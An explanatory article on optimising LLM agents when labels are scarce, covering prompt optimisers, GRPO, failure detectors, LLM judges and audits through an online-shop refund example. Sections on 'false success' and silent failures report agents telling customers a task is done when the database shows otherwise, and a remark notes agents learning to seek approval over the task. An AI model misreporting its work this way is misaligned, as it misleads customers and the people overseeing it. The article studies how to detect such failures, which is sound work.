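# Improving LLM agents from their failures when there is no labelled training set

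## What agent optimisers do and where they need labels

An LLM agent is a large language model that works on a task over many steps, calling tools and reading what they return. Companies use agents to answer customers' questions, search internal documents, write code and look up insurance claims. When an agent makes mistakes, a developer can read the bad conversations and rewrite the agent's instructions by hand. Agent optimisers are programs that automate much of this work. They run an agent on many tasks, change something about it, and keep the changes that raise its score.

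The score normally comes from labels. A label is trusted information about a task or an attempt at it, such as the correct answer or a reliable pass/fail verdict. A team that has just deployed an agent often has no labels, only a log of conversations, and the ones someone has read tend to be those that went wrong.

An online shop might use a support agent to handle refunds and address changes. *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark for agents that talk to customers, includes a similar retail agent. The agent can read and write the shop's databases only through tools, and a written policy limits what it may do. The retail policy of the successor benchmark, *τ²-Bench* (2025), requires the agent to authenticate the customer, list the details of any change and obtain an explicit "yes" before it writes to the database. The agent transfers the customer to a human only when the request falls outside its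 powers.

An agent's harness is everything around the model that shapes its behaviour while the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, stay fixed. It consists of the policy text, the tools, any memory or automatic checks, and the code that connects them. A run, which many papers call a "rollout", is one attempt at one customer's request. A trace, which many papers call a "trajectory", is the record of a run, with its messages, tool calls, tool results and final output.

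Suppose a customer wants to return a kettle and have a second, unshipped order sent to a new address. The agent authenticates her and gets her confirmation. It then refunds a credit card, although she paid with PayPal, and changes the default address in her account instead of the address on the order. She thanks it and leaves. The trace records every step, but nothing in it marks the run as a failure.

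### The loop, and four jobs for labels

Most optimisers share one loop. They run the agent on some tasks, score the runs, propose a change, score the changed version, keep the better one and start again. Singh, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents are Strong Prompt Optimizers*, write it for prompts as

p(t+1) = Π[ p(t) ⊕ ρ(p(t), φ(t)) ]

where p(t) is the current prompt, φ(t) is the feedback from its runs, ρ proposes an edit, ⊕ applies the edit and Π decides whether to accept the result. For the shop, φ might be thirty traces with their scores. The proposer ρ might be a second language model that reads them and adds the line "refund to the original payment method". And Π might be a rule that keeps the line only if the pass rate on fifty other requests goes up.

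Labels do four separate jobs in this loop:

1. Detection: they identify the runs that failed.
2. Correction: they show what the right result was.
3. Selection: they rank candidate versions of the agent.
4. Estimation: they measure how well the final version performs, on tasks that played no part in the earlier steps.

On a benchmark, one label can do all four, so the differences between them are easy to miss. Each task in *τ-bench* has an annotation of the correct database writes, and the simulated customer's instructions allow only one outcome under the policy. Comparing the final database with that annotation shows whether any run of any version succeeded, and the annotation also shows what the agent should have done. From a bare pass or fail, the shop would learn that the kettle conversation went wrong but not that the money should have gone to a PayPal account.

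It also matters whether a label belongs to a task or to a run. When a reviewer marks the kettle conversation as failed, they judge only one version of the agent, and someone will have to judge the different conversation that the next version produces. A task label, which records the correct outcome, can be used to grade every later version. Selection and estimation therefore need labelled tasks or a judge that is available for each new run.

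### Prompt search: DSPy and MIPROv2

In the DSPy framework, a developer writes an agent or pipeline as a program of language-model calls, and an optimiser chooses the wording of each call's prompt. *Optimizing Instructions and Demonstrations for Multi-Stage Language Model Programs* (Opsahl-Ong, Ryan et al., 2024) introduced MIPRO, one of DSPy's best-known optimisers, whose later version MIPROv2 is still a common baseline. MIPRO's stated requirements are only the program, a metric and training inputs, plus the correct final outputs if the metric uses them. Five of the paper's seven tasks need those outputs because they are scored by exact match or accuracy.

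MIPRO first runs the program on training inputs and keeps the traces whose score reaches a threshold. The inputs and outputs in those traces become demonstrations, which are worked examples to paste into the prompts. A second language model then drafts candidate instructions from summaries of the data and the program and some of the demonstrations. Finally, a Bayesian search uses the scores so far to predict which combinations of instructions and demonstrations are worth trying. It scores each combination it tries on a small random batch and periodically scores the best-scoring combinations on the full training set. The experiments used 500 examples for training, 500 for development and up to 2,000 for testing.

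The optimiser uses labels to detect failures when the threshold sorts the traces, and to select candidates throughout the search. Correction comes from successful runs, which serve as examples of how to do the task. A team that has only failures has no such examples, and the paper's results suggest how much this could lower scores. On HotPotQA, whose questions need facts from two Wikipedia articles, the unoptimised program scored 36.1% on the test set. The best instructions-only method reached 39.3%, demonstrations alone reached 46.2%, and the two together reached 46.4%. Most of the gain therefore came from successful runs. Even the instructions-only score depended partly on them, because the model that drafted the instructions could see demonstrations.

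Instructions helped more than demonstrations when the task had conditional rules. In a variant of HotPotQA where the required answer format depends on whether the answer is a person, a place or a date, optimising instructions alone raised the score from 6% to 14.6%, while optimising demonstrations alone raised it to 10.4%. A refund policy with many conditions such as "if the order has shipped" looks more like this variant, which is mildly encouraging for anyone who hopes to work from written rules. But Opsahl-Ong and colleagues started that experiment from a prompt that already stated the rules, and they report that their optimisers had little ability to infer the rules of a complex task unaided.

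### Reflective prompt evolution: GEPA

MIPRO reduces each run to a number. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a language model to read the traces, explain what went wrong and rewrite the prompt. The method assumes that every task comes with "evaluator metadata", such as a gold answer, a grading rubric or unit tests.

GEPA divides its labelled tasks into a training set for feedback and a validation set for selection, and scores the original prompt on the whole validation set. Then it repeats these steps until its budget of runs is gone:

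1. Pick a prompt from the pool of candidates, favouring prompts that hold the best score on many individual validation tasks. (Always picking the one with the best average tends to get the search stuck.)
2. Run it on three training tasks. A feedback function returns a score for each run and a text about it.
3. Give the prompt, traces, scores and texts to the reflecting model, which writes a new instruction for one part of the agent.
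4. Run the new version on the same three tasks. If the average score rises, add it to the pool and score it on the full validation set.

At the end GEPA returns the candidate with the highest validation average.

The feedback text supplies the correction. For HotpotQA and for HoVer, a claim-checking task, it uses the labels to list the relevant documents that the system has yet to retrieve. The equivalent for the shop would be a note attached to the trace, such as "expected refund to PayPal, agent refunded credit card". A reflecting model that reads this note has much less to work out than one that reads the conversation alone.

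The data sets are small by the standards of machine learning, though a new team would struggle to match them:

| Benchmark | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (multi-document questions) | 150 | 300 | 300 |
| HoVer (claim checking) | 150 | 300 | 300 |
| IFBench (following precise instructions) | 150 | 300 | 294 |
| PUPA (protecting private data in queries) | 111 | 111 | 221 |
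| AIME (competition mathematics) | 45 | 45 | 30, each repeated 5 times |

On these and a sixth benchmark of mathematics problems, GEPA raised the average score of Qwen3 8B, a small open model, from 45.2% to 54.9%. MIPROv2 reached 47.8% and reinforcement learning reached 48.9%. Reinforcement learning used 24,000 runs per benchmark, while GEPA used about 3,900 on average. Reinforcement learning scored higher than GEPA on AIME, 38% to 32%.

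GEPA needs few runs, but it reduces the need for labels less than its low run count suggests. Agrawal and colleagues note that most of its runs are for validation, where the scores are used only to choose between candidate prompts. Counting only runs on training tasks, GEPA needed between 79 and 737 to reach its best prompt. A team that replaced only the labels used to correct prompts would therefore still need labels to choose between them, which takes most of the runs.

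*Simplicity is Enough* (Dumitrescu, Rusu and colleagues at UiPath, 2026) replaces GEPA's evolving pool of prompts with a single agent that runs evaluations, reads the worst results and revises the prompt. This method matched or beat GEPA and MIPROv2 on most of six public benchmarks with two to seven times fewer evaluation runs. It has no validation set and picks the best prompt by training score, but it still grades every run against criteria such as reference outputs or expected tool calls.

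Singh and colleagues, at Microsoft, drop selection. They give a coding agent a fixed collection of traces, let it write its own analysis code, and use whatever prompt it produces, for about $1.60. When every method was limited to the same pool of tasks, theirs gained an average of 16.6 percentage points over four benchmarks, against 10.9 for GEPA. On τ² retail, the benchmark closest to the shop, the two scored almost the same (40.0% and 39.2%, up from 32.5%). The result is good evidence that an optimiser can do without a validation set, but it does not show that one can do without labels, because the traces include a reward for each run, and in all 24 logged sessions the coding agent computed rewards or pass rates from them.

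### Reinforcement learning: GRPO

Reinforcement learning changes the model's weights instead of its prompt. The best-known method for language models is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). For each task the model makes a group of G attempts, and a scorer gives each attempt i a reward r(i). GRPO turns the rewards into advantages:

A(i) = (r(i) − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

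Training then makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and attempts with a negative one less likely. Suppose the shop's agent tries the kettle task eight times in a sandbox and succeeds twice, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each success gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58.

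If all eight attempts fail, every reward is 0, so the mean and every numerator are also 0. (The standard deviation is 0 too, so implementations usually add a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero.) The rewards then produce no gradient, meaning no direction in which to move the weights. Only a penalty term remains, which keeps the model close to an earlier copy of itself and carries no information about refunds. The same happens if all eight attempts succeed.

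Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove an exact version of this for pass-or-fail rewards. If k of the G attempts are correct, the update for that task, leaving aside the penalty and GRPO's limit on step size, is

g = σ × (s₊ − s₋), with σ = √(k(G − k)) / G

Here s₊ is the average direction in weight space that makes the correct attempts more likely, and s₋ is the same for the incorrect ones. With eight attempts, σ is 0.5 for an even split, 0.33 for a single success and 0 for none. A task that the agent solves with probability p produces a unanimous group with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G, which is about 66% for eight attempts at a 5% success rate. Over the 215,608 problems of Big-Math, a mathematics collection with recorded success rates, they put the share of unanimous groups at 44%. Hard tasks also need far more attempts to get 95%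 of the signal that a very large group would give, with 69 needed at a 5% success rate compared with 11 at 50%.

Several variants of GRPO deal with unanimous groups, mostly by avoiding them. *DAPO* (2025) keeps sampling new tasks until the batch contains only mixed groups. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) argues that this discards hard tasks along with easy ones and so biases training towards tasks of medium difficulty. It varies the number of attempts per task instead. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (August 2026) argues that DAPO's filtering makes training less efficient, and proposes amplifying advantages according to difficulty. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book about training on one or a few GPUs, advises readers whose reward stays at zero to check the variance within groups and the code that extracts answers, and then to consider partial credit.

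All of these methods assume that some attempt will succeed and that something will recognise the success. GRPO can work without being given the right answer, so it doesn't need correction labels. But it needs detection on a very large scale. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 attempts per question from a set of about 144,000 questions, and every attempt needed a score. The GRPO runs in the comparison with GEPA also needed selection, with a validation check every 20 training steps to decide when to end training.

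### Why deployed agents lack this data

Temyingyong, Jain and colleagues (2025) introduce *ROAD*, a method for turning failed runs into new instructions. They call the lack of labelled data a cold-start problem. Engineers with a new agent, they say, have messy production logs, shifting edge cases and no curated data set, and cannot stop development to label thousands of examples. The team, which works at two software companies, does not measure how common this situation is or what the labelling would cost, but the description is plausible for several reasons.

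Good labels take expertise and repeated checking. According to *MUA-RL* (2025), a paper on training tool-using agents, τ-bench has only 115 retail and 50 airline tasks, each written so that a single outcome is correct. Its maintainers corrected some of the tasks after release, and *The Art of Tool Interface Design* (2025) lists further corrections. In one task, the expected action used a credit card although the customer had asked to keep PayPal. In another, the customer's script did not make clear that the agent should change only the default address, not the address on the order. An agent could have handled either request sensibly and still failed. Specialists made these mistakes on a small, public, widely used set, so a shop that asks its support staff to label conversations between calls should expect more of them.

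Some tasks have no single right answer. Lee, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Harness Self-Improvement*, study agents that produce whole code repositories, which people judge on correctness, fit to the task, reproducibility and code quality. They found no single reliable metric for these repositories and had a language model compare two outputs at a time. Support conversations have a milder version of this problem. There are many acceptable ways to refuse a refund that the policy forbids, so a reply can't be checked by matching it against one reference string.

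Some actions cannot be undone or repeated, which is a problem because the loop needs fresh runs for each candidate. Singh and colleagues point out that search-based optimisers use the environment, a simulated user and the metric for every revision. A shop cannot refund the same kettle eight times to measure how often the money reaches the right account. Its log has one attempt per request, but GRPO needs a group of attempts from the same starting point. The shop can build a sandbox with simulated customers, but that takes a lot of work, and the simulated customers may not ask for what real ones do.

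Labels also become outdated. If the shop shortens its return window from 30 days to 14, some of last month's labels will be wrong, and new requests will differ from the ones on file.

### Four data situations

Working without labels means quite different things in different papers. *ROAD* reports "zero pre-labeled training data" for its production test, yet its algorithm accepts a new prompt only if the prompt scores higher on a data set. It helps to ask which of the four jobs a team can already do.

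| Situation | What the shop has | Detection | Correction | Selection | Estimation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No labels at all | Unsorted traces | No | No | No | No |
| A verifier but no answers | A program that can check any run | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, on unused tasks |
| Failures only | Traces already marked as failed | For those runs | No | No | No |
| A few labels | Perhaps 20 tasks with known outcomes | For those tasks | For those tasks | Weakly | Weakly |

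Without labels, successes and failures are mixed together in the log, and the optimiser has to use some other signal wherever it would have used a label. Lee and colleagues describe one such method, TTHE, which develops several versions of a harness on each batch of unlabelled tasks and has a judging agent pick one using indirect signals from the runs. Another substitute is majority voting, in which the system answers the same question many times and treats the most common answer as correct.

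A team with a verifier, a program that decides whether a run succeeded, is in a much stronger position, because the verifier works on new runs and the team can often get correct results by retrying until one passes. GRPO needs little else, and Self-Harness, a method that edits an agent's harness, accepts or rejects its edits by counting verifier passes. But some verifiers depend on labels. The one in τ-bench compares the database with annotated answers, so a method that uses "only the verifier" there is using an answer key. Without such answers, the shop could write a verifier that checks that a refund goes to the original payment method, does not exceed the price paid, and follows an explicit "yes". This verifier would catch the misdirected kettle refund but miss the address mistake, because changing a default address is an allowed action.

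A collection of failed runs already involves some labelling, because a complaint, a transfer to a human or a review identified each run as a failure. The quality of that detection limits every later step. The kettle customer thanked the agent and left, so her run would probably be missing. The collection also doesn't show how many runs there were in total, so a hundred failed refunds could come from two hundred requests or from twenty thousand. And it contains no successful runs. If a new instruction stops the agent from issuing refunds at all, replaying the wrongly granted refunds will show an improvement but miss the customers who were owed money and used to get it.

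Twenty labelled tasks are plenty for correcting an agent, because one clear example can be enough to write a missing rule, but they are very few for estimating how often it succeeds. If the agent passes about half its tasks, the standard error of a pass rate measured on 20 tasks is 11 percentage points, and Singh and colleagues report about 7 points even for their test sets of 40 to 50. Dumitrescu and colleagues argue that when labels are this scarce, a validation split may be too small to select on reliably and leaves fewer examples to learn from, so they optimise and select on the same tasks. The winning version's score on those tasks will therefore tend to be too high, and a team can measure by how much only with a separate test set, which requires still more labels.

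## Detecting failures in deployment without labelled answers

At the online shop, a run might enter the pool of failures because a tool call crashed, a customer got angry or a language model graded the transcript as a failure. Each of these signals is a detector that misses some failures and flags some runs that went fine.

Suppose the shop's agent handles 10,000 requests in a month and fails on 1,000 of them. A detector catches 60% of the failures (its recall) and wrongly flags 5% of the successes (its false-alarm rate).

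| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |
| Succeeded | 450 | 8,550 | 9,000 |
| Total | 1,050 | 8,950 | 10,000 |

Only 57% of the runs in the pool are real failures (this is the detector's precision). An optimiser that treats every run in the pool as a failure will search for mistakes in 450 runs that contain none, and it will miss the 400 failures that the detector didn't flag. The pool's size doesn't reveal these errors. The detector flags 10.5% of all runs, close to the true failure rate of 10%, because the false alarms roughly offset the misses.

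Precision also falls as the agent improves. If the agent failed on only 100 of the 10,000 requests, the same detector would flag 60 failures and 495 successes, so about nine in ten flagged runs would be false alarms.

### Tool errors and rule checks

Exceptions, timeouts and error codes are already in the trace, but they don't always mean the agent made a mistake. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) sorts failure records from GitHub and the research literature. Its GitHub records include 315 failures of external tools or APIs and 178 cases of an agent misusing a tool. These are counts of reports, so they don't measure how often each problem occurs. An agent can also hit a timeout, try again and finish the task.

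Many mistakes, like the two in the kettle conversation, produce no error. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) report that tool errors separate failed from successful runs on τ-bench with an AUROC of 0.68. AUROC is the chance that a detector gives a random failed run a higher score than a random successful one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

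A program that checks rules can catch some failures that error codes miss. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, built a simulated refund desk where a script handles every request correctly and a second program inserts a single fault into some of the runs. A checker with eight rules, on matters such as refund amounts, identity and the order of steps, caught every fault of four types and raised no false alarms on 100 clean runs. It caught none of the faults in which the agent invented a promise to the customer or looked up the order a second time instead of reading the policy. Another rule, which required the agent to use tools in a fixed order, caught all the skipped policy lookups but also flagged 27 of 47 real-agent runs that had passed the original eight rules. Strict rules about procedure can easily flag an agent for doing a job in a different order.

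Checks on the final result can miss violations of procedure. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) cites an analysis by Cao and colleagues of τ-bench runs that had counted as successes. In between 27% and 78% of those runs, the agent reached the right database state but broke the required procedure, for example by skipping a policy check.

### Complaints, corrections and departures

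Users can notice mistakes that no rule covers, but few of them press a feedback button. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) analyzes about 36,000 turns between 372 Google developers and a coding assistant. The developers gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on 0.6% of turns, while a language model that read their follow-up messages found negative sentiment in about 7% and positive in about 1%. After the researchers added a step to stop the model from mistaking pasted error messages for anger, human raters agreed with 85% of a sample of its negative labels.

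Other chat logs also contain more criticism than praise. In *DRIFT*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) report that GPT-4 labelled 12% of about 89,000 ChatGPT conversations as showing dissatisfaction and 5% as showing satisfaction. For *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) hand-labelled every user turn after the first in 109 conversations. They found feedback, mostly negative, in more than half of the later turns.

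The rates differ so much partly because the studies count different things. Liu and colleagues count rephrased requests and requests for more detail as negative feedback. A user who asks for a label on a chart's axis may be pointing out a flaw, or may only just have thought of adding one. Even with a fixed definition, automatic detection was poor. GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, found 36% of the feedback in these conversations, and 61% of what it flagged was feedback. A current model would probably do better.

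A specific complaint is much more useful than a bad rating. "I paid with PayPal" identifies the failure and gives the right result, which are two of the four functions of a label. But training on complaints doesn't reliably improve a model. When Liu and colleagues used the content of complaints to generate better answers for training, the model improved on short questions but not on longer, more complex ones.

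Customers can also be wrong. A shop that treats every complaint as a failure will collect many correct refusals of refunds that the policy forbids. Nam and colleagues give the same warning about developers, who may be frustrated by a correct answer or happy with a subtly wrong one. (Approval has the further problem that an agent can learn to seek it at the expense of the task.)

A transfer to a human doesn't always mean the agent failed, because the shop's policy requires transfers for some requests. In the τ-bench runs, a detector that looked for give-up phrases reached an AUROC of only 0.59. Abandoned sessions are even harder to interpret, because customers may leave when they are satisfied. In *TRACE*, Zhao, Misra and Pandey (2026) describe an Amazon system that treats an abandoned session as an explicit sign of dissatisfaction, along with thumbs-down ratings and tool errors. They tested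 it on 75 synthetic traces, which can't show how often real customers leave satisfied. A second contact about the same order is probably a better sign of failure, although it may come weeks later.

### LLM judges

An LLM judge can grade every run, including those where the customer gave no feedback. Its accuracy depends heavily on the information it is given and the kind of failure it has to detect.

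Mohammadi gave a 14-billion-parameter model only the customer's request and the agent's final reply. The model flagged 45% of the faults that left the refund outcome intact, but also 33% of clean runs. It could not have detected the four fault types that didn't change the reply, because its input was the same with and without them. When shown every step and told to check each one, the same model flagged every fault of those four types and none of 100 clean runs, though it still missed most of the invented promises. An 8-billion-parameter model with the same instructions flagged every clean run, so a team should test its judge on clean runs as well as faulty ones. These results are encouraging for step-by-step checking, but the faults were artificial and the correct procedure had only six steps.

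Runs by real agents are harder to judge. Advani studied "false success", in which the agent tells the customer that it has completed a task but the database shows that it has not. Advani tested five judge models on τ²-bench under several sets of instructions, and none distinguished these failures from true successes with an AUROC above 0.65, even with the full task specification. The judges tended to treat confident closing messages as evidence that the work was done. When each detector could flag only 10% of runs, the best judge found 13% of the false successes, while a simple classifier based on word counts found 72%. However, the classifier was trained on labelled runs, and Advani estimates that it would need 50 to 100 labelled examples of each class to work well in a new domain.

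Newer judges do much better on a different test. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) reports AUROCs of about 0.92 for GPT-5.6 and 0.93 for Claude Opus on AgentRewardBench, a collection of web-agent runs graded by experts. These models are more recent than Advani's, and the test also includes failures in which the agent doesn't claim success, so it's hard to say how much of the improvement comes from each difference.

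Good ranking doesn't guarantee a good failure pool, either. At the default threshold, the LLM judges in this comparison recognised only 35–65% of the successful runs, so a team that collected every run they rejected would put between a third and two thirds of its successes in the failure pool. A judge that gives a confidence score lets the team choose a better threshold. Unintended side effects, like the kettle customer's changed default address, remain difficult to detect. The paper's specialised decision models detected them with F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, of between 6.5% and 35%.

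A judge can also notice problems that never reach the pool. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, used generated conversations to examine a deployed ordering agent for a Singapore coffee brand. In one batch of 100 conversations, the automatic quality gate reported no failures, while human reviewers found 23 distinct defects. Across 220 conversations, the judge behind the gate wrote notes about suspected bugs in 125. Of these notes, 114 described problems with order confirmation or the contents of the cart, and 113 of those were filed under "brand voice" because the scoring form had no category for them. The gate ignored the scores anyway, since it responded only to hangs and a few fixed checks. Zhang and colleagues didn't measure how many of the notes were correct, and a team would need to keep such notes to check them.

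### Detectors trained only on successful runs

Most agents succeed more often than they fail, so a team might instead learn what normal runs look like and flag whatever deviates. This is called one-class learning. Yeh, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success*, apply it to individual steps with a method called OAT:

1. A language model processes the run. OAT averages its internal activations over each step t and compresses them to 64 numbers, h(t).
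2. A small network learns from successful runs how these numbers change as a run unfolds. It is a neural controlled differential equation, which treats the steps as points on a continuous curve and updates its state along that curve.
3. For a new run, the network produces a reconstruction ĥ(t) of each step. The anomaly score is e(t) = ‖h(t) − ĥ(t)‖², which is large when the step doesn't fit the pattern of successful runs.
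4. OAT flags steps whose score exceeds a threshold. The main experiments set it so that about 20% of steps in held-out successful runs would exceed it.

The team trained and calibrated OAT on 103 successful runs, then tested it on 88 failed runs whose faulty steps they had marked by hand. OAT reached an F1 of 0.435, compared with 0.181 for GPT-5 and 0.255 for picking a step at random. Two standard anomaly detectors that score each step separately reached 0.411, so most of OAT's advantage over GPT-5 seems to come from learning on successful runs, and little from the differential equation. Once the activations are available, OAT takes about 7 milliseconds per run, while GPT-5 took about 40 seconds.

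OAT finds suspicious steps in runs already known to have failed. It would need a different threshold to detect which runs failed. The successful runs averaged about seven steps, so if each step had an independent 20% chance of being flagged, 79% of successful runs would contain at least one flagged step.

Naagarajan and Streif do score whole runs. They take the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the agent's activations over trusted successful runs, and measure how far each step of a new run lies from that mean:

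z(t) = ‖(h(t) − μ) / σ‖ / √d

where d is the number of activations. The highest z(t) in a run is its score. On 660 τ-bench runs by a small Llama model, of which only 64 succeeded, this gave an AUROC of 0.79. Simply counting steps gave 0.72. Most of the failures were cases where the agent gave up, and performance fell to 0.62 on failures without any tool error. With a threshold that flags 10% of successes, only a quarter of the flagged runs would be real failures if 5% of runs failed, and only 6% if 1% did.

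Neither method removes the need for labels, because someone still has to establish which runs succeeded. Yeh and colleagues had a language model grade each run against the benchmark's rubric, then checked every verdict by hand. If the shop used every run that drew no complaint as a reference, the kettle conversation would help define normal behaviour. Naagarajan and Streif found that their detector remained useful when about 30% of the reference runs were unlabelled failures, but that the reference was no longer valid when the agent changed. An optimiser changes the agent repeatedly, so the shop would have to keep collecting new trusted runs.

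### Silent failures

A silent failure is a plausible wrong result that nobody reports. For *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 label 100,000 ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. The model marked 63% as failures of some kind. The user gave no overt sign of a problem in 79% of these, the failure was visible in 12%, and the rest were mixed. Often the user left or accepted a confident wrong answer.

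The 79% figure overstates how often users stay silent when they have a chance to object. In 63% of the conversations the user wrote only one message, and in longer conversations the share of failures that were invisible fell to 50%. Potts and Sudhof also had 2026 models answer 2,000 of the old prompts. The new answers had far fewer failures, and most were still invisible, but no user was there to react to them.

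Customer-service agents have the same problem. In Advani's retail and airline data, the agent claimed to have completed the task in 45–48% of failures. In telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check whether the fault was fixed, the figure was 3%. Telecom was the only domain with such a check, so other differences may explain the gap, but it makes sense that customers report the failures they can see. A customer can tell at once that their phone still has no signal, but may not notice a missing refund for weeks.

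These failures make the pool unrepresentative as well as incomplete. Suppose half of the shop's 1,000 failures are obvious and half are silent, and the detector catches 90% of the obvious ones and 30% of the silent ones. Its overall recall is still 60%, but the pool now contains 450 obvious failures and 150 silent ones. If a new instruction fixed every obvious failure, the number of real failures in the pool would fall by 75%, but the total number of failures would fall by only 50%. Reading more of the pool won't correct this, because the 400 missed failures, 350 of them silent, aren't in it.

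### What to log and how to audit

The shop should log complete traces, including tool arguments and results, since a transcript of the messages alone would not show the refund to the wrong account. It should also record the versions of the model and harness, and the relevant database entries before and after each run. It should link later events, such as repeat contacts, reversed refunds and corrections by staff, to the run that caused them. For each flag, it should record the source, score and any notes, so that the team can measure each detector separately.

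To estimate recall, people have to review some runs that no detector flagged. Checking only the flagged runs gives precision but reveals nothing about misses. In the 10,000-run example, the shop could draw 200 flagged and 200 unflagged runs at random. If the reviewers judge perfectly and the samples are typical, they will find about 114 failures in the first group and 9 in the second. Scaling up gives:

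- Caught failures: 1,050 × 114/200 ≈ 599
- Missed failures: 8,950 × 9/200 ≈ 403
- Recall: 599 / (599 + 403) ≈ 60%
- False-alarm rate: (1,050 − 599) / (10,000 − 599 − 403) ≈ 5%

The false-alarm estimate is fairly precise, but the recall estimate is not. Nine failures in 200 unflagged runs give a 95% interval of about 2.4% to 8.3% for the true failure rate, which puts recall between roughly 45% and 74%. Reviewing 600 unflagged runs would narrow that to about 51–68%, so most of the reviewing time should go to unflagged runs. The shop can also review a larger share of riskier runs, such as those with large refunds or scores just below the threshold, as long as it scales up each group's failure count separately and still samples some of the rest at random.

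Once the team knows both error rates, it can estimate the true failure rate from the share of runs flagged, using the Rogan–Gladen formula:

true rate = (flagged rate − false-alarm rate) / (recall − false-alarm rate)

In this example, the formula gives (0.105 − 0.05) / (0.60 − 0.05) = 0.10, the correct failure rate. If recall were 45%, the same flags would imply a failure rate of nearly 14%. Zhang and colleagues point out that the formula can't help when a detector flags nothing, as happened with their quality gate. The detector's error rates may also change when the agent or its customers change, so the shop should repeat the audit after any large update.

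Reviewers also miss defects. Two annotators independently checked 80 of the coffee agent's conversations and agreed on 72. One found 15 defective conversations and the other found 9, and in seven of the eight disagreements, one of them had missed a real defect. The shop should have two people review at least part of the sample, with the order record next to the transcript. It should add any failures they find among the unflagged runs to the pool with extra weight, since each of the nine unflagged failures in this example represents about 45 runs.

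## Finding the cause of a failure

Once a team has collected failed runs, it has to decide what to change. Failure attribution means identifying the step, component or outside cause responsible for a failed run. If the team gets this wrong, it may write rules against harmless behaviour, or rewrite the agent's instructions when a tool is at fault.

### What failures alone can't show

Suppose the agent handles 1,000 requests and fails on 200 of them. Someone reads the failed runs and finds that in 160 of them the agent changed the database without asking the customer to confirm. It is tempting to blame the missing confirmation. But the 80% figure only describes how often the agent skips the step when it fails. The shop needs to know how much skipping it raises the chance of failing, and that depends on the 800 successful runs:

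| Successes that skipped the step | Failure rate when skipped | Failure rate when not skipped |
|---|---|---|
| 640 of 800 | 160/800 = 20% | 40/200 = 20% |
| 80 of 800 | 160/240 = 67% | 40/760 = 5% |

Counting behaviours in failed runs alone can't show whether a behaviour is linked to failure. For example, suppose an agent fails 200 of 1,000 runs and skips a confirmation step in 160 of those failures. If it also skipped the step in 640 of the 800 successful runs, the failure rate is 20% with or without the step. If it skipped the step in only 80 successful runs, the runs that skipped it failed about thirteen times as often as the runs that didn't.

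Software engineers have the same problem when they look for a faulty line in a program. They run many tests, record which lines each test executes, and rank the lines by how closely they are associated with failure. Ge, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Who is Introducing the Failure?*, list several scoring formulas for this, including one called Ochiai:

score = n(cf) / √[(n(cf) + n(uf)) × (n(cf) + n(cs))]

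Here n(cf) is the number of failed runs that contain the behaviour, n(uf) is the number of failed runs without it, and n(cs) is the number of successful runs that contain it. For the skipped confirmation:

- With 640 successes that skipped it: 160 / √(200 × 800) = 0.40
- With 80 successes that skipped it: 160 / √(200 × 240) ≈ 0.73

A team with only failures doesn't know n(cs). If it enters 0, the score is √(160/200) ≈ 0.89 in both cases, and the formula only ranks behaviours by how common they are among failures. Greeting the customer, which happens in every run, would score 1, the maximum. Even with the successes included, the scores are useful only for ranking, because greeting the customer still scores 0.45 although it has nothing to do with failing.

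The shop can recover much of this comparison without labelling any successes, as long as it has kept its full log. A random sample of all runs shows how often the agent skips the step overall, and Bayes' rule gives

P(fail | skip) / P(fail) = P(skip | fail) / P(skip)

The right-hand side is 0.8/0.8 = 1 if 640 successes skipped the step, and 0.8/0.24 ≈ 3.3 if 80 did. This works only if the pool is representative of all failures, and it often isn't. If customers mostly complain about changes they didn't expect, the pool will contain too many runs that skipped confirmation, and the ratio will be too high.

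Even an accurate ratio shows only a correlation. The agent might skip the confirmation mainly when customers ask for several things at once, and it might fail in those cases because it forgets one of the things they asked for. A rule to always confirm would then prevent few failures.

### Comparing failed runs with successful ones

FAMAS, a system by Ge and colleagues, applies the software method to teams of agents. It reruns a failed task 20 times and uses a language model to turn each log into a list of actions, recording which agent took each action and the resulting state. FAMAS then merges entries that mean the same thing and scores every action in the original run. It uses a formula related to Ochiai, adjusted for agents that act more often than others and for actions that an agent repeats within a run.

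The team tested FAMAS on Who&When, a benchmark of 184 failed runs from *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025). Random guessing identified the responsible action in 14.4% of the runs, plain Ochiai in 21.7% and FAMAS in 29.4%. A diagnosis took 105 minutes on average, mostly for reruns and processing their logs. A bigger obstacle for the shop than time is that it would need a sandbox in which to repeat the kettle conversation 20 times, and a pass or fail verdict for each repetition. If all 20 failed, FAMAS would have no successful run to compare them with.

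David, Mulian and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Feature Analysis*, make the comparison with runs the agent has already produced. Their method works as follows:

1. It groups the model calls in the traces by system prompt, so that it can analyse each part of the agent separately.
2. A language model reads samples of outputs from passing and failing runs and names the features that distinguish them, such as the conditions or reasons they mention.
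3. The method records which features each output has and fits a decision tree that predicts success or failure from them.
4. Another language model reads the tree and writes corrective statements, which go straight into the prompt of the relevant part. The method never tests the new prompt against alternatives.

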